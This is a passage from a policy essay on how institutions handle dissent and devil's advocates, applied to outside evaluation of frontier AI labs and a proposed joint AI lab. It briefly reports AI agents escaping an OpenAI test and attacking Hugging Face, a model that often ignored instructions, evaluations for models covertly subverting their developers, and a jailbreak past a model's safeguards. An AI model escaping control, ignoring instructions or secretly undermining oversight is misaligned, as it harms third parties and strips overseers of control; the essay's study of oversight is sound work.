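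A natural explanation is that nobody knows what a devil's advocate really thinks. A second experiment tested this by counting the solutions people proposed and rating their quality. In one version the participants didn't know the devil's advocate's own opinion, in another they knew he disagreed with what he was saying, and in a third they knew he believed it. The sincere dissenter still did better than all three. So even a critic who believes his own brief may have less effect if everyone knows a rule required him to write it.

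The Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* offers as a reason that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. It also says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong.

These findings do not contradict the management studies, which compared a devil's advocate with no opposition. Together they suggest that an assigned critic is better than none, and a sincere one better still. But Nemeth and her colleagues measured how widely people thought, and a council also needs to reach the right answer. Their participants also heard the same words from both kinds of critic, whereas in practice the two would write different briefs. An assigned critic with access to the model might find a danger that a sincere one without access could only suspect.

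A council that looks for sincere dissenters has to decide which ones to appoint. Ministers who want a particular answer can easily find someone who sincerely believes it, and everyone in the Climate Working Group may have believed what they wrote.

### A British recommendation that is still open

In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), on how well the country had prepared for the pandemic, recommended much wider use of red teams. Under one of its ten recommendations, all four governments in the United Kingdom would regularly use red teams to challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice behind their planning for major emergencies. The members would come from outside government and the civil service.

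Bringing in outsiders would address the main weakness of the nuclear red teams, whose members mostly come from the same small group of laboratories. That alone would not have prevented the problems with Team B or the Climate Working Group, since both relied on outsiders. Ministers who recruit a red team for emergencies would also need a rule about the range of views among its members, or someone else to choose them.

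In its January 2025 response, the government accepted that red teams are an effective way to scrutinise planning, but Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* describes ministers as non-committal about introducing external ones. In its June 2025 update on each recommendation, the UK Government (2025) marked the one on publishing reports about the country's preparedness and resilience as closed, but not the one on red teams.

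## What does a minority report tell the people who read it?

Staff choose whether to write a minority report, so ministers can treat its existence as a sign that a proposal may be dangerous, even if they can't follow the argument. This sign is useful only if staff object to dangerous proposals more often than to safe ones.

An example with invented figures shows how much ministers could learn from a minority report. Suppose that one in ten of the proposals a joint lab sends to its council is unsafe, and that some of the staff dissent on 80% of the unsafe ones and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 100 proposals, the council would receive 26 with a dissent, of which 8 would be unsafe. A dissent therefore raises the chance that a proposal is unsafe from 10% to about 31%. Only 2 of the other 74 would be unsafe, so the chance falls to about 3% when no one dissents.

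Now suppose the staff fear reprisals and dissent only a quarter as often, on 20% of unsafe proposals and 5% of safe ones. A proposal they dissent on still has a 31% chance of being unsafe, because they are still four times as likely to object to an unsafe proposal as to a safe one. But a proposal they don't dissent on now has a 9% chance of being unsafe, so the council learns almost nothing from their silence. Ministers who didn't know about the fear would still put that chance at 3%.

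Fear might also deter staff who are unsure of their objections more than those who are confident. If the staff dissented on 20% of unsafe proposals and only 1% of safe ones, a dissent would raise the chance that a proposal was unsafe to 69%. Ministers would be right to take a dissent seriously, but they would receive one for only two of the ten unsafe proposals.

| Invented case | Dissent on unsafe proposals | Dissent on safe proposals | Chance of danger after a dissent | Chance of danger after silence |
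|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff dissent freely | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Fear discourages every objection equally | 20% | 5% | 31% | 9% |
| Fear discourages mainly doubtful objections | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |
| A rule requires a counter-case every time | 100% | 100% | 10% | (never silent) |

The last row shows that receiving a compulsory opposing brief leaves the chance of danger at 10%. A voluntary dissent would also lose its extra value if dissenting became too easy and too effective. If the council held back every model that drew an objection, staff who disliked a project for some other reason would object to its safe models too, and the rates in the first two columns would move closer together. A small personal burden on dissenters helps to keep dissent honest, but if the burden is large, the council can't tell whether silence means that staff have no objection.

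### What the dissenters wrote about Iraq

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war, the US intelligence agencies produced *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a National Intelligence Estimate, the same kind of document that Team B had attacked in 1976. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade unless stopped.

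The nuclear judgement relied heavily on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most of the agencies thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and called them compelling evidence that it had restarted its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, thought the tubes probably had another purpose, although it agreed that Iraq was reviving the programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research found the evidence for a revived programme inadequate and thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets.

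The dissenters were right about the tubes. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the information the agencies had before the war pointed to rockets. After the invasion, inspectors found no revived nuclear programme, so the State Department had been right about that too. But the inspectors also did not find the chemical and biological stockpiles that the agencies had described, and no agency had dissented from the judgement that Iraq had such weapons. A reader who took the lack of dissent as reassurance would have been most misled about those weapons.

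Counting how many agencies took each side would also have misled a reader, as Goldman's argument about numbers suggests. Most agencies favoured the centrifuge theory, but the Energy Department had the government's uranium enrichment specialists. A reader who asked which agency knew most about centrifuges would have given the Energy Department's view much more weight than one vote among many.

### Who got to see the Iraq dissents

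The disagreement was hard to miss in the full classified estimate. The first paragraph referred to the State Department's alternative view, which had its own box at the end of the key judgements, and the Energy Department's doubts appeared on page 6. Senator Bob Graham, who then chaired the intelligence committee, urged his colleagues to read all 92 pages before the vote. He later said that the dissents and qualifications in the estimate had led him to vote against the war.

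The dissent also reached the president. According to the National Journal (2006), he received a one-page summary in early October 2002 that gave both departments' view that the tubes were for conventional weapons.

The public, however, got a version without these disagreements. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two texts and found that the unclassified one left out the dissents by the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force. Where agencies had disagreed, it attributed the majority view to "most analysts". It also dropped the phrase "we assess" from a sentence about chemical weapons, so the agencies' opinion that Iraq had restarted production was presented as fact.

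The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* describes how some later official reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 declaration to the United Nations, left out the State Department's doubts about a reported uranium deal. It adds that administration officials played down the two departments' views on the tubes.

It is hard to say how much a more prominent dissent would have changed. The president had seen the disagreement on a single page, and the full estimate persuaded few legislators besides Graham to doubt its conclusions. Legislators may also have had reasons for their votes unrelated to the tubes. But a dissent can't influence people who never see it, and most people who rely on a long technical assessment read someone else's summary of it. A joint lab's ministers would probably read summaries too, often written by colleagues of the majority.

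### Named dissents at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency advises the European Commission on which medicines to authorise. Its committee for human medicines has one member from each EU country and up to five additional scientific experts. Like a joint lab's council, it includes people from many governments, but they are meant to give scientific opinions, and their governments may not give them instructions that conflict with that task.

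Under the European Medicines Agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), the members try to reach a consensus. If they fail, the committee can recommend a medicine only if more than half of all members entitled to vote, including absent ones, support it. Otherwise its opinion counts as negative. Members who disagree with the opinion must give their reasons in writing. The agency attaches these and the dissenters' names to the opinion and publishes the reasons. Members from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway cannot vote, but the agency also attaches their disagreements.

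If a company asks for a re-examination, the European Medicines Agency waits for the result before it publishes the dissenters' names, according to its *Guidance document on voting in the framework of discussion and adoption*. This gives the dissenters some protection while the company can still contest the decision.

The rules of procedure also require a second review of every new medicine, whether or not anybody disagrees with the first. One member, the rapporteur, leads the assessment. Another, the co-rapporteur, must write either a critique of the rapporteur's report or a full report of his own. Unlike the author of an opposing brief, the co-rapporteur may agree with the first assessment, so the committee learns something when he disagrees.

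Dissent is fairly rare. The committee reached 92% of its opinions by consensus in 2024, according to *From Ambition to Execution*, a post on the cancer news site OncoDaily. The European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2024* lists 114 positive and five negative opinions on new medicines. If the 92% applies to those 119 opinions, the members did not reach consensus on about ten medicines.

Disagreement was much more common in difficult cases. Between 2016 and 2020 the committee asked the companies behind 28 cancer applications to answer its remaining objections in person. It approved 17 of the applications, nine of them with between two and eight members dissenting. Members dissented on one kidney-cancer treatment and one breast-cancer drug that the committee first refused and then approved after re-examination.

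A dissent at the agency is therefore probably a sign that the decision was hard. It is less clear whether medicines approved despite a dissent are more dangerous. To find out, researchers would have to compare the later safety records of medicines that the committee approved with and without dissents. Doctors and regulators may watch disputed medicines more closely and so notice more of their side effects, and the comparison would have to account for this.

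*Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 155 disagreements over new drugs at the agency between 2011 and 2015. Only 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline. The other 137 were between disciplines or between a discipline and the agency's leaders, so most involved people trained to look at different things. A joint lab whose safety staff were all machine-learning engineers might get fewer dissents than one that also employed chemists and security specialists, even if its models were just as dangerous.

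### Objections that the majority buys off

A committee that prefers consensus gives its majority a reason to bargain with dissenters. The chair of the European medicines committee is supposed to work towards agreement and to call a vote only if that fails. A member with doubts might agree to support an approval if the others add a warning or exclude some patients. Seven of the 17 cancer approvals covered fewer patients than the company had asked for. Similarly, in 11 of the 12 cases in which American reviewers disagreed about whether to approve a drug at all, the agency approved it but required further study or measures to manage its risks. (It attaches such conditions to many new drugs, so the disagreement may not have been the cause.)

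Bargains like these can make a decision safer. If members who worry about patients with weak hearts get those patients excluded, the danger they saw may be gone, and they have no reason to write a dissent.

A report can mislead its readers when the majority changes the wording to satisfy the minority but doesn't change its mind. Suppose seven of a joint lab's testers think a model's safeguards will last a year, and three think outsiders will break them within a month. After a long meeting, all ten sign a report saying that the safeguards should last "several months". None of them believes this, but ministers who read the report will think that all ten do. The ministers would have learned more from a report that gave both estimates.

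Using the invented figures from the start, suppose the majority persuades the staff who dissent freely to drop half of their dissents in return for changes. If the changes remove the danger whenever there is one, a proposal that arrives without a dissent has a 2% chance of being unsafe. If the majority changes only the wording, the chance is 7%. The council receives the same number of dissents in both cases, so it can't tell from that number which kind of bargain the staff made. It would need to know what the dissenters first objected to and what changes they got for dropping their objections.

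One protection is to have experts write down their own estimates before they meet. Bargaining could still change the final report, but the council could compare it with each expert's original estimate.

### Minority views in the US House of Representatives

According to the archived guide *Required Elements of Committee Reports*, the rules of the US House of Representatives require a committee to print members' supplemental, minority or additional views in its report, so members don't have to bargain for space. Members have at least two more calendar days after the committee approves a bill to file these views. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules that Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) also lists this right. For an oversight report filed after a Congress's final adjournment, members get at least seven days.

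A minority report can also tell readers who dissented. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* notes that members who submit minority or dissenting views must sign them, while members who agree with a report need not sign it.

The majority can't keep a minority's views out of the report, but readers may learn little from the mere fact that a member has objected, because members of the smaller party often oppose the larger party's bills anyway. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of bills are seriously flawed, and that the smaller party objects to 90% of the flawed ones and 75% of the rest. An objection then raises the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 12%. Readers would usually learn more from an objection by a member of the majority party, who has more to lose by making one.

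If one country on a joint lab's council voted against every release and attached a dissent each time, the other governments would soon stop reading its dissents. They might then overlook one that contained a new test result.

Two days would also be too short for most technical dissents. A legislator can explain why a bill is bad policy in that time, but an engineer who doubts a safety test may need weeks to repeat it. If the deadline allowed him only to state his doubts, the council would receive unsupported claims when it could have had verifiable evidence.

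### What dissent costs at a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's nuclear power plants, has tried for decades to make dissent safe for its staff. An employee who helps write or review a draft document can formally refuse to agree with it, which the NRC calls non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. The NRC's directive allows these opinions on any established technical, legal or policy issue related to the agency's mission.

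Few people have used the second procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, two or three a year in an agency with several thousand staff, and had decided 24 of them. It concluded that the process was sound and was encouraged by a survey in which only 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use it.

The number may be small because staff who can object to a draft settle most disagreements before the agency takes a position. It would also be small if staff were afraid to object.

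Several findings suggest that staff fear the consequences of dissenting. In 2000 the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found a strong belief among staff that filing would harm their careers. Employees saw many of their managers' actions as retaliation, and some cases had gone unanswered for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that the share of employees who felt unable to disclose a suspected violation of the law for fear of reprisal rose every year from 2010 to 2015, when it reached 13%. More than half said that their co-workers would not use the non-concurrence process. The same page also reports that only 15% of employees were *willing* to file a differing professional opinion, but this is the reverse of the agency's own figure and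 probably a misreading of it.

The people who did object gave the worst account. Renee Pedersen, a former manager of the dissent programmes, studied reprisals for the agency, using 2013 and 2016 surveys of employees who had used the programmes. Citing an unredacted copy of her study, Utility Dive reported that everyone who answered the 2016 survey felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement.

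That result comes from very few people. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, staff file fewer than a dozen differing professional opinions a year, and the surveys were voluntary and anonymous. Employees with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. Some may have missed a promotion for reasons unrelated to their dissent.

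For interpreting silence, though, whether managers punished dissenters matters less than whether staff thought they did. An engineer who has heard that every recent objector was punished will probably keep quiet even if the story is exaggerated. Suppose staff in the invented example objected to only 2% of unsafe proposals and 0.5% of safe ones. Silence would then lower the chance that a proposal was unsafe only from 10% to 9.9%, so ministers could reasonably ignore it.

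The agency has kept trying to repair the system. In 2019 the NRC was considering new ways for staff to report retaliation and planned to survey all employees. Its later directive on differing professional opinions cites the study of reprisals. Yet when former commissioners, managers and staff met in June 2025 to discuss the agency's culture, one of their four sessions was again about improving how employees can disagree, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). A joint lab could quickly copy the NRC's procedures, but ministers could infer little from a lack of dissent until the lab had visibly promoted dissenters for years.

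## Who argues against an AI lab's own assessment today?

The people who check frontier AI companies from outside mostly work for small nonprofits. They can contradict a company's management without risking a promotion, but the company decides what to show them. They investigate and report what they find. Unlike consumer advocates in electricity hearings, they have not been assigned to argue a side, so nobody has told them to argue against a release.

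The best known group is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It and Redwood Research both study the risk that people will lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is covertly working against its developers, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.

### Short visits and close ties

Outsiders have done much of their testing in a rush before a release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model, but SecureBio got only four and cut back its plans. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power". No law required them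 to admit evaluators at the time, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from some free computing power for using their products. It has disclosed that this and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic chose as an evaluator, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies.

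A government could guess the direction of Accenture's bias more easily than METR's. METR has a reason to be gentle because it needs the companies' goodwill, but it also has a reason to be alarmed because its staff and presumably its donors care about the dangers of AI. In the models of opposed experts, the listener must know which way each adviser leans, and that is hard to tell with METR.

In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff and a Redwood researcher examine its records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. Because there was so much material, they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as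 significantly worse than a human researcher's. Their report still helped the public see how large the attack had been and how badly the agents had behaved.

### What the companies promised and what they signed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

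Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that evaluators should see the safety information the company cannot publish because it would help malicious actors or competitors, and should give the public their evidence and conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

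METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is allowed to tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without approval, but those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission. Biological details clearly call for care, but the rule covers the whole review, so Anthropic could also withhold one that was merely embarrassing.

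OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies how models behave) and Goodfire (which analyses their internal workings).

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices, with access close to an employee's | Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information |
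| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow questions | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could work against their developers unnoticed (six people, four months) | OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are (six weeks) | OpenAI may ask for the removal of non-public information; nothing about internal-only models |
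| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | OpenAI may remove confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

Goodfire is the least like a critic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

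Transluce describes its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It says it takes no money from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will list its requests and OpenAI's answers in its public report, and will explain how any refusals affected its conclusions.

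Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its terms do not provide for any government to receive them, so officials will probably have to rely on the public version, which will not cover models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI recently cancelled the release of one model, Astra 6.1, because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. A government might well want to know how a model like that behaved, but Transluce could not publish results about it while OpenAI kept it in-house.

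All of these OpenAI arrangements are pilots. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate concerns. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

### Two METR reviews of Anthropic

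In the autumn of 2026, METR published two reviews about Anthropic, sixteen days apart. They show how much an outsider's findings depend on the terms of the visit.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of Anthropic's internal Risk Report of August 2026. The section covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked from that report alone and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

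The lack of redactions is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic had little reason to censor a commentary on a document it had written itself. Like the author of an opposing brief without access to the model, the reviewers could not run their own tests or search the records for anything Anthropic's staff had missed.

METR saw far more in its later review than in its earlier one, although it could disclose far less. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The investigation took 11 weeks, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in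 training compute did not explain this, and it attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Human researchers still directed the work and used the models largely as assistants.

Some of the evidence came from Anthropic's own measures and staff. METR used the company's version of a public benchmark index. In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a twelvefold gain is hard to reconcile with progress that has roughly doubled, although the newest model had been in use for only part of that year.

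Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. So METR's staff could verify the findings, but other readers mostly have to decide whether they trust METR.

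A suspicious reader can usually learn something from what a company hides, but this works less well with an AI lab, because the same fact may be both alarming and commercially valuable. For example, a training method that let Anthropic's models do much of the research on their successors would worry governments and interest competitors. If Anthropic hid the details, readers couldn't tell whether it mainly wanted to avoid alarming governments or to keep the method from competitors.

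The redactions also went further than the terms Anthropic had announced in October, which limited removals to a few categories. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The 11-week investigation ended in early November, so it must have begun around August, before Anthropic announced the new terms, which may explain the difference. METR's next report will be a better test of the October terms.

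METR and Anthropic did not take opposite sides in this assessment. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. A government that wanted strong cases for and against the alarming interpretation would have had to ask somebody else to write them. By early December Anthropic had postponed its next large training run until at least January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), but METR's findings may not have influenced that decision.

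Earlier in the year, METR used a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had to approve any non-public information in the public report. The private reports contained more information than the public one, and METR does not list governments among their readers.

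### How much Apollo may see at OpenAI

Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI comes closest to arguing the opposing side, because Apollo starts from a set of claims and tries to disprove them. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this design for embedded evaluations of the risk that models secretly work against their developers. The claims at OpenAI are that training did not reward models for subversion (covertly undermining the developers' control), that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

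Each claim is that something is absent, so an evaluator has to look nearly everywhere to confirm it. On 4 December news outlets reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale, a safety research group that has studied the terms, expects that Apollo will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

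Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). He said evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest ever run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, as well as to transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while talks were still going on.

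Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. The two sides may agree about the facts, since one very large training run can also be just one part of one model's training. That run could be the best place to look for misbehaviour, but examining it could still leave three of the four claims mostly untested.

Publicity was probably Apollo Research's strongest means of pressure. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo had made the right to explain its limits in public an essential condition of the work. Without that right, an evaluator unhappy with its access, such as one at a secret government project, could only complain privately or leave.

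### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. It said the violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

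KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's and Korbak's accounts of their dismissals. Balesni says he learned in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak says OpenAI blamed how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could still do because the company had never removed the access she had once needed for her work.

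OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It says that all three employees broke its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders say that an investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the employees' open letter. OpenAI has not published the evidence, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

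Outsiders can't settle this. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, even to an invited evaluator. But the company also decides what counts as leaking rather than helping an evaluator, and an employee who is unsure of the limit will say less than it allows. The three warned that their dismissals were already making former colleagues more cautious. Whatever OpenAI's real reasons were, fear alone may keep people quiet, as at the nuclear regulator.

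OpenAI's November terms also limit conversations with staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to alignment colleagues.

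Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from unverified claims being published. But an engineer who suspects that a colleague hid a bad result could tell Apollo only with OpenAI's knowledge, and Apollo could not publish the claim without OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof.

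### Testers who work for governments

Governments have some testers of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best funded, with an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year. The British institute had early access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first restricted because of its hacking abilities. The institute has no commercial interest in the companies it tests, although many of its staff used to work for them or for safety organisations.

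The institute can report its findings directly to the government that funds it, something evaluators embedded at a company cannot always do. But it relies on labs to grant access voluntarily, and it has no power to stop a release. Its staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, so the public can't easily learn whether they disagree with a lab or with one another. According to the column, they discuss their worries about new models in private.

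The United States chose a more secret process. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that the White House then said it would keep the framework secret. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

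In De Mooy's account, the process had run for eight weeks with no published criteria or time limits. She accepts that some technical detail should be secret, but argues that the government could publish which abilities trigger a review and the range of possible outcomes. Export rules for encryption worked this way for decades. Companies knew which key lengths needed a licence, while the government's methods stayed classified. She also wants a company that disagrees with a finding to get a written explanation and a right of appeal.

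The officials who run the American reviews may argue among themselves, but outsiders cannot tell. A developer who does not know the reasons for a finding cannot show that it is wrong.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed that order, the government restricted two AI models without any such review. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 30 June.

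Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the order to Amazon, whose security researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order followed after a 24-hour scramble. When Rasser wrote in late July, it was still unclear whether any third party had checked the finding or whether Anthropic had had a proper chance to answer it. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

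Amazon could have been biased for or against Anthropic, because it develops competing AI models but is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. The finding may well have been correct, and the researchers may have reported it because they were worried. Rasser also mentions that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company asked for limits on how the military used its models. Some observers called the June order retaliation, but his argument does not depend on that.

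The government could have learned much more from a quick check than from the jailbreak. To use invented figures, suppose officials thought there was a 20% chance that a model's safeguards were dangerously weak. If skilled researchers can find some jailbreak in 95% of dangerous models and 80% of the others, a report of one should raise that chance only to 23%. Suppose an independent tester then checks whether the jailbroken model gives attackers serious help that they could not get elsewhere, and finds that it does for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of the others. Finding such help would raise the chance from 23% to 73%, while finding none would lower it to 3%. The government should therefore have wanted a second opinion even if it trusted Amazon completely.

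Rasser proposes a permanent agency that could begin a 72-hour emergency review when a threat seemed acute. It could then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency got independent validation and published its reasons within 30 days. This would put the burden of proof on the government. It would also give the lab's experts something specific to answer, which the letter of 12 June apparently did not.

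The dispute over the June order reached a court only after the models had gone offline. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the government had no legal authority to issue the order. The court might decide that question without considering whether Amazon's finding was sound.

Another lawsuit may test a lab's own account more directly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and what he says were 79 other incidents that showed a loss of control. Unlike the embedded evaluators, the state's lawyers have the job of arguing against the company, though about events that have already happened. In American civil cases each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, so the lawyers may also see records that OpenAI would not have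 volunteered.

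## What rules would a joint AI lab need?

The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work largely on terms the companies set. Governments that founded a joint lab could set the terms themselves, before the lab had any results it might want to hide.

### What the published plans leave out

Several detailed plans for a joint lab cover money, votes and security but not how member governments would find out what the lab knows. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single guarded facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. They don't describe how its members would vote or who would advise them. Yet MAGIC would stop building whenever it couldn't prove its models safe, so somebody would have to judge the proof. Under the plan in *Taking control* (2023), which also calls for MAGIC, work could go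 ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe, and members would need a rule for when those experts disagreed. Miotti (2026), one of MAGIC's designers, now wants a ban and argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another warning.

More recent plans involve fewer countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with AI talent and computing power but too little of either to keep up with the United States and China on their own. To keep decisions quick, governments would oversee the project but leave its appointed leaders free to run it. The blueprint doesn't cover who would tell the governments whether the leaders were right. Public AI (2025) is promoting a similar lab under the name "Airbus for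 AI".

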